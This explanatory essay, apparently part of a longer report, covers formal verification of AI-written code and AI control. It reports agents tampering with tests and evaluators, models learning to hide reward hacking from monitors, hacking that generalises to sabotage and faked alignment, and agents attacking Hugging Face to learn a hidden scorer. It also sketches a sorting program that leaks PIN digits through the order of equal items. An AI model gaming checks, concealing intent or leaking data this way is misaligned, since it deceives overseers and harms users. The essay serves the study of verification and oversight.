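All these checks are useless if the agent can approve its own work. Strelbytska and colleagues therefore ran the proof-writing agent, an AI reviewer and the ordinary scripts that control acceptance under separate user accounts. The agent can request acceptance, but only the scripts can grant it, and they do so only if the proof passes the mechanical checks and the reviewer approves it. The scripts record each decision in a signed log that the agent can read but can't change. The reviewer's mistakes do little harm because the reviewer can block a proof but can't make an invalid one pass.

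The reviewer matters more when an agent claims that a task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues showed that letting agents report a task as impossible reduces cheating, but an agent can also use this option to avoid hard tasks. In one case, an agent had to prove that a group of computers never has two leaders at once. It claimed that this was false and described ten steps that led to two leaders. The reviewer found that the first step could never happen, because the specification required one set of messages to equal two different sets. The agent then proved the property.

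That proof involved no cheating, but it showed very little. The same kind of error prevents any computer in the group from becoming a candidate for leader, so no leader is ever elected and the requirement that there never be two holds trivially. No check against cheating would reject such a proof, because the fault is a vacuous specification, which is a failure of premise 1.

### What training on the verdict selects for

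In a simple form of training, a model makes many attempts and then learns to imitate those that passed. Suppose that honest attempts pass with probability h, and attempts that game the evaluator pass with probability g. Among the attempts that passed, the odds of gaming to honest work are

odds after selection = odds before selection × g/h.

Suppose 1% of honest attempts at a hard task pass and 50% of gaming attempts pass. If the model games in 2% of its attempts, about half of the passing attempts are gamed. If it then learned to imitate those passing attempts exactly, it would game about half the time, and 98% of the next round's passes would be gamed. Real training moves a model in smaller steps but in the same direction, even if nobody intends it.

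On easy tasks h can exceed g, and then training makes gaming rarer. The pressure to game comes from tasks where honest work seldom passes. The worst tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, so only gaming earns a reward. A faulty test suite merely wastes attempts when a user is looking for one program, but during training it teaches the model to cheat.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a defence against this. An AI judge explores each training task and removes those with unclear instructions or with tests that don't match the instructions. These flawed tasks were much more common among the tasks that the team's model never solved. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two of three versions of SWE-bench and similar results on the third.

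The team also had an automated reviewer check a model's attempts at training tasks for suspicious behaviour. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of the attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
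| Writing the patch with the evaluator in view | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Some of these actions are legitimate, such as searching a project's history, which programmers do every day. The Qwen team concludes from the low pass rates that its precautions had removed most of the advantage of tampering. The low rates may also mean that agents tamper mainly when a task is too hard for them, in which case tampering could still have raised their chances of passing. Only finding the solution elsewhere was clearly associated with success, and that is also a correlation across different tasks.

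To discourage these behaviours, the team added a monitor to training. It examines the commands, network use and edits in each attempt, and reduces the reward if they match a list of suspicious patterns. Periodically, an AI reviewer reads recent attempts and adds new patterns to the list. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
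|---|---|---|
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, without suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The paper's introduction attributes the fall from 28.57% to 0.56% to the quality judge and the monitor together, but the comparison varies only the monitor. The last row is the sum of the other two. The model trained with the monitor had a test pass rate nearly eight percentage points lower than the model trained without it. Choosing between them by pass rate would therefore have favoured the model that cheated in about four out of ten passes. In the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of clean passes collapsed, as one would expect if training were selecting for gaming.

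The 0.56% is less certain than it appears, because the monitor used to train the model also counted the cheats. A model can lower that figure by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Ghosh summarises, found that monitoring a model's written reasoning caught far more reward hacking than monitoring its actions. But with too much training against that monitor, the model kept hacking and learned to hide its intent. Updating the list of patterns should help, but it would be stronger evidence if people who had no part in designing the monitor read a random sample of the unflagged passes.

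Filtering proofs during training has a similar purpose. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, a model trained without it "will tend to cheat more and more in its proof generation". The paper gives no figures for this. Cheating is easier to filter out of proofs than out of ordinary software, because the forbidden moves appear in the submitted text rather than having to be inferred from behaviour.

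Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves outside programming tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, to fake agreement with its training goals and to attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

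The researchers told the model about the cheats, so the study shows what can follow once a model has learned to hack, but not how often models discover hacking unaided. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but no longer generalised to wider misbehaviour. A model that does generalise this way gives users of the protocol a reason to care about every premise, because a generator with bad aims is the most likely to exploit any premise that is only approximately true.

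### Strong agents and their scorers

Gaming also makes it harder to measure what the strongest agents can do. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider them robust. There is no neutral way to count a cheated task. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Leaving it out changes the mix of tasks, probably by removing hard ones.

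The next month, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. This finding is tentative, because motives are hard to establish from messages and written reasoning. If it is right, the agents attacked an outside company to learn about an evaluator they could not see. Hiding the evaluator worked well in ImpossibleBench, but it is a protection only if the agent can't gain access to it. With agents this capable, preventing that access has become a computer security problem.

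### Must the evaluator keep improving?

The Qwen team concludes from its experiments that "verification must co-evolve with the generator". Any evaluator only approximates what the user wants, and users often can't say what they want until they see a program that gets it wrong. Training pushes models towards programs that score well, even when they aren't what the user wants. The team saw this with AI judges of web pages. When a judge scored source code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised the score. A judge that scored what happened when a script clicked through the page did not reward longer code.

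The team also cites Rice's theorem in support, but the theorem allows sound evaluators, such as proof checkers. A sound checker rejects every program that violates the specification, whichever generator wrote it. If the specification is right, a stronger generator is therefore no reason to change the checker.

Real proof checkers do change. Lean's developers fixed two kernel errors in July 2026, Verus began to require that loops finish, and Vero's graders banned a language feature after an agent had exploited it. Each change resembles co-evolution, but Lean's repairs brought the kernel closer to an unchanging standard, the rules of its logic, and two of the newer Lean checkers come with proofs that they meet it. A list of suspicious behaviours has no such standard, and nobody can prove it complete. Vero's screening of new definitions falls between Lean's repairs and such a list, since it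 depends partly on a language model's judgment of what a definition is for.

The claim therefore holds for test suites, monitors and AI judges, which the Qwen team trained with, and for specifications. A fixed checker can't detect that the user also cared about speed, or that a protocol with no leaders is useless, and the look of a web page may have no specification at all. The claim doesn't hold for the step from a specification to a verdict, where a checker can in principle be finished.

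If an evaluator is improved only after someone spots an exploit, the fix also always comes too late for the programs already accepted. In training, the next round can correct for this. But a program in use stays in use until someone checks it again, so each new version of the evaluator has to be run on everything that earlier versions accepted.

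## What a passed check shows about an untrusted AI's work

If the first three premises hold for one stated property, such as returning the input in order, a pass shows that the program has that property for every input, whoever wrote the program. But the generator also determined the program's many other properties.

### What a correct sorting program can still do

Take a program that sorts customer records by age. Its specification requires the output to be in order of age and to be a rearrangement of the input. Programs that meet it can still differ in several ways:

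- *Running time.* A program that compares every pair of 1,000 records makes 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, needs fewer than 9,000.
- *Side effects.* One program only sorts, while another also copies the records to a stranger's server.
- *The order of equal items.* If two customers are both 40, either may come first.

When a specification allows more than one output, a generator may choose badly through carelessness or use the choice to do harm. Suppose a program must sort 20 customers by age, and the customers form ten pairs, each sharing an age that no other pair has. The specification allows either order within a pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 correct outputs. A hostile program could use the order to encode ten bits, enough for three digits of a PIN from a field that the published list leaves out. Anyone who knows the encoding could then read the digits from the correctly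 sorted list.

A pass is also weak evidence that the generator can be trusted. If an honest system and a hostile one waiting for a better opportunity to do harm would each pass 90% of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds that the system is honest. A hundred verified programs would then give no reason to run the system's next program unverified.

### Taking the freedom away

The user can settle the order of equal items by adding one clause to the specification, requiring records with the same age to keep their original order. Every input then has exactly one acceptable output. Limiting running time is harder, because the user needs an agreed way to count steps and the generator has to prove that the program stays within the limit. To prevent side effects, the user can run the program in a sandbox without access to files or the network, but then has to trust the sandbox.

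Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, argues that a language model can't be trusted with any choice that it could make badly. He recommends that the user add automatic evaluators for everything that matters about a program until no such choice is left. He calls this goal, zero degrees of freedom, an aspiration.

Regehr's best example comes from compilers. Before a program runs, a compiler tries to work out which binary digits of a value are certain, using small routines called transfer functions. A transfer function is sound if it never marks a digit as certain when that digit could vary, and precise if it identifies many of the certain digits. Either goal alone is easy to game, since a function can be sound by marking no digits as certain, or catch every certain digit by marking them all. Regehr gave OpenAI's agent Codex one tool that verified soundness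 and another that measured precision. The functions it wrote were better than any he had seen in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, or in his group's earlier work. They were also very long, and he had set no limit on code size.

A C compiler that Claude wrote with fewer evaluators passed a large standard test suite but still had 34 bugs that made it translate programs wrongly. Regehr believes two existing tools that generate random test programs would have prevented these bugs. The compiler's optimisation passes also made little difference to the speed of the compiled programs, which he attributes to the lack of an evaluator for speed. Nobody has rerun the project to test either explanation, and he calls the one about speed speculation.

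Regehr knows of no good evaluator for some qualities, including sound architecture, freedom from needless complexity and a polished interface. For example, one agent added an elaborate system for coordinating parallel tasks to a program that runs only one task at a time. Evaluators cover security only partly, because random testing can miss the misuse of a cryptographic function. Regehr concludes that current agents' code is generally unsuitable where these qualities are important.

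A specification detailed enough to settle every choice may be as long as the program. A specification for sorting can fix every output in a few lines without describing a method, but a payroll system has hundreds of rules about tax and leave, and its specification has to contain all of them. A user can completely specify the part that handles card numbers and leave the screen layout to the model, although a misleading screen can also be a security flaw.

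### Questions with checkable answers

The idea of relying on a dangerous system's answers is older than coding agents. In work on this idea, an *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warned in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that this restriction isn't enough, because most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating people through their answers.

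In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask either of two restricted designs. A *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose its answer from a short list. With 1,024 possible answers, it can convey at most ten bits, which leaves little room for manipulation. A *counterfactual oracle* earns a meaningful reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Both designs run for one limited episode and optimize only for the reward within it. Armstrong reminded entrants that each question must come with an automated way to check the answer.

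One of his examples is choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team, and the user funds it along with another team picked at random. After a year, the oracle gets its reward if people judge that the team it named did better.

Unlike in the protocol, the user acts on the answer a year before the verdict comes. With the counterfactual oracle, nobody scores the answers that people read. The check gives the oracle an incentive to answer well, so the user has to trust that the oracle cares only about its reward.

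Commenters on the contest challenged that assumption. One entrant conceded that his own proposal did not guarantee that training would produce a system with the intended goal. Another suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on a research forum, with a machine-learning model scoring how close the prediction came. He noted that the oracle might game this evaluator by writing text that attacks the scoring model. Another objection was that the oracle might honestly predict a message written by a hostile future AI. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020) reports that the best questions for the counterfactual design asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

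Formal proofs allow a stricter arrangement. The user asks whether a theorem is true, a proof checker examines the oracle's proof, and the user sees only the word "proved" or nothing. A sound checker will not accept a false theorem, and the user never reads text that might be manipulative. The oracle still decides which proofs to supply. If it is hostile, it could prove the safety of every component except the one it hopes to attack, and the user could not distinguish this from an ordinary failure to find a proof.

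### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, extends the approach from programs to actions in the world. The extended approach requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes in that model, and a verifier. An AI system that proposed a controller for a power grid, for example, would also supply a *proof certificate*, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as an efficiently checkable argument that the controller, combined with the world model, satisfies its specification.

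Many such specifications would limit a probability instead of forbidding an event. Suppose the certificate proves that the probability of a blackout is at most ε according to the model. If the model's probability for any event can differ from the real one by at most δ, then

real probability of a blackout ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, the user knows only that the real risk is no more than about 1%. A better proof can lower ε, but finding out how large δ is requires measuring the grid. Researchers can build some of this uncertainty into the model by using a range of probabilities and proving the result for the whole range. The user then has to trust that the true probabilities lie within that range.

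Max Tegmark advocates a related method for neural networks. In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a system that extracted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as Python code. The team then used Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the network's training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the extracted code, so users have to run that code instead of the network to benefit from it.

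*Secure program synthesis*, which several research groups and companies took up in 2026, is limited to software. An AI system produces a program S, a specification φ of what makes S secure, and a proof P that S satisfies φ. Supporters imagine a small, more controllable model helping people to state φ, while a powerful model writes S and P. An ordinary, non-AI proof checker then accepts or rejects the result.

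The difficult part is φ, because no mathematical definition separates secure behaviour from insecure behaviour in general. What counts as secure depends on what a program's users want it to do. An app that lets anyone read its documents has a serious flaw if they are medical records, but not if they are newspaper articles. Developers also cannot rely on a library of standard properties, since each property has to refer to the observable behaviour of a particular program.

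### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which checks each output before anyone uses it.

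Fast progress in AI disrupted the plan in two ways. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised models because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The progress did more damage to the gatekeeper strategy, which had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that events had falsified this hypothesis, and a gatekeeper can't protect people from an AI system that somebody else runs without one.

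Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She aims to make society more resilient and wants AI agents to build and verify secure software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls equipment such as a power grid, but the existing projects will run to completion.

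By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents, and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can adjust their ambitions as AI improves, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. ARIA also invited proposals for adversarial evaluation, which tests premise 1 well because an attacker looks for whatever the specification left out. ARIA presents the projects as tests of whether AI can help prove production software secure, so the funding alone isn't evidence that it can.

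HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, is an encouraging precedent. Its verified components, such as the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs has historically grown too fast with system size to be practical for larger systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that. She writes that the trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and review. Her thesis leaves open how much AI can help if it isn't fairly reliable and aligned with its users' aims.

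### Can a proof cover the physical world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal proofs can't guarantee an AI's safety in the physical world, at least not soon. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and people have no complete rules for biology or human behaviour. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

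The threats that most worry AI safety researchers are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

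One reply is that Dickson demands too much, because the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. These guarantees concern a device's behaviour and need no simulation of the body. But their specifications are weaker. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list may still make a dangerous unlisted one.

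Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote with Tegmark one of the proposals that Dickson criticises, replied with a broader defence. He said that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events and that engineers have formal models of their own fields. He added that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design new ones to be verifiable. A trusted checker could then let people safely use designs from an untrusted AI system.

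Other commenters disputed the step from physics to engineering. Engineers often connect one level of description to another by experiment, using approximations that work only for a particular application, so knowing the laws that govern atoms doesn't give them a usable δ for a power grid.

Another commenter showed that the difficulty arises even before physics is involved. A developer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that a program can't harm anything outside it is much harder than proving that it is safe from outside harm. For example, a proof that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would need a description of that server, including its unknown bugs, and of every other system the program might reach.

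Omohundro also predicted that AI systems would prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests he was right. But that doesn't settle the dispute with Dickson, which is mostly about models and measurements. Stronger provers make it easier to derive conclusions from a model of a cell without making the model accurate.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, accepts that AI should help write verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. It argues that developers who offered only verified tools would lose out to those who offered generally capable AI. Omohundro's own aim is to protect infrastructure from attack, which is more limited than proving that a general AI system always acts safely. He accepts that an AI system hiding outside that infrastructure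 could be a huge problem.

### Ordinary software and changing requirements

Most business software relies on services that nobody has verified, such as databases and payment processors. Suppose an online shop must never charge a customer twice for the same order. The shop's program sends a charge to a payment company and receives no answer, so it sends the charge again. Any proof that this is safe depends on the assumption that the payment company recognises and ignores the repeated request. If the company doesn't, the customer pays twice, even though the proof is valid and the shop's program meets its specification.

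Developers can reduce this risk by writing such assumptions down and checking them while the program runs. The shop could compare its orders with the payment company's records every hour. It would find the double charge only after it happened, so it could refund the customer but not prevent the charge.

Success in mathematics may also transfer poorly to software. A mathematical theorem is usually short and rests on a few established definitions, though its proof may take great ingenuity. In software, the proof steps tend to be simple, but the theorem refers to a whole body of code, and most of the definitions are new. The Riemann library shows that AI systems can handle enormous proofs, but it proves a short, well-examined theorem, and a company's billing system has no equivalent.

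Results on code are more direct evidence. In the Vero benchmark, the best agent fully verified 27 of 43 repositories, so much of the skill does transfer. But the specifications came with the benchmark, and its repositories did not depend on outside services during the proof.

Another difference is that programmers keep changing their software and may have to prove it again, while mathematicians need to prove a theorem only once. Even unchanged code can fail verification after the prover is updated. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a set of memory operations that Ochem had verified seven years earlier in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The code was still correct, but a newer version of the prover searched for proofs differently and no longer found them. Ochem estimated that the repair would take him several days. An AI agent did it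 in about an hour, with a few hints.

Ochem is an executive at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, but he published the repaired code, so anyone with the prover can check the result. This is a single case, and the task was relatively easy because the specification hadn't changed and the code already contained most of the reasoning for the proof.

When a specification changes, people have more work to do. Suppose a shop's software has a proof that a customer's total spending never falls, and other proofs depend on that fact. When the shop starts to give refunds, the fact is no longer true. An agent may be able to rewrite all the affected proofs overnight, but somebody still has to decide what should be true now, such as whether a refund also cancels the loyalty points, and then read the new specification. Automating the proofs doesn't reduce that work, and may increase it if it encourages people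 to change the software more often.

### Which tasks suit the protocol

The protocol suits a task if people can state what they want briefly, the statement stays the same for years, and the result depends on little that nobody has verified. On that basis, tasks fall roughly into this order, from best to worst:

| Task | What the specification can capture | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | The theorem, often in one line | Whether the definitions are right, and why the theorem is true |
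| Cryptographic routines | The exact output, from a public standard | Leaks through running time, and unverified code around the routine |
| Compilers | That the translated program behaves like the original | The speed of the translated program, and the accuracy of the processor model |
| Business software | Selected rules, such as one charge per order | Rules nobody wrote down, outside services and ease of use |
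| Research plans | Details such as whether the budget adds up | Whether the research is worth doing and will work |

A cryptographic routine can produce correct outputs and still leak its secret key through its running time. If it takes slightly longer when a digit of the key is 1, an attacker who times enough runs can work out the key. The specification therefore needs an extra condition, such as that the sequence of steps doesn't depend on the key. The libcrux case shows that errors in the surrounding code can also undo the benefit of a passed check.

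A compiler's main specification is short, but it relies on long formal descriptions of the programming language and the processor. Many users share these descriptions, which change slowly, so experts can justify examining them closely, as they did with the definitions in Lean's mathematical library.

Business software is more mixed than its place in the table suggests, because a team could verify the part that moves money and leave the rest to tests and human review. A pass then supports a limited claim, such as "this component never charges an order twice if the payment service ignores repeated requests". A buyer who can check the payment service can use that claim, but a seller who shortens it to "verified" would mislead buyers.

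Research plans suit the protocol worst because the important question is whether the experiment will teach anyone anything, and a program can't check that in advance. It can check a plan's arithmetic or statistical code. Armstrong's scheme for choosing projects required a year's wait and then human judgment. An untrusted system could therefore write plans that steer a laboratory towards work that serves the system's own aims, even if every part that a program can check is correct. Ammann lists research planning as a possible application of ARIA's tools, but a certificate would cover the plan only relative to a formal model.

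### Companies' claims by late 2026

Metz reports in the New York Times that the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to verify the world's software with Lean. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and the companies want AI to do it in hours or days. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of &Truth, argues that the methods behind the recent results in mathematics also apply to software. But Metz warns that training AI to verify code is significantly harder and that someone must first write the specifications.

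Independent evidence is strongest for mathematics, where people outside Anthropic rebuilt and rechecked the Riemann library. For software, much of the evidence comes from each system's developers, as with CryptoProver and Ochem's repair. Outsiders can check a public proof, which makes such reports easier to test than most company claims. But outsiders also have to examine the specification and the code around the proof, as in the bug hunt on lean-zip. None of these results covers a complete commercial application together with the services it depends on.
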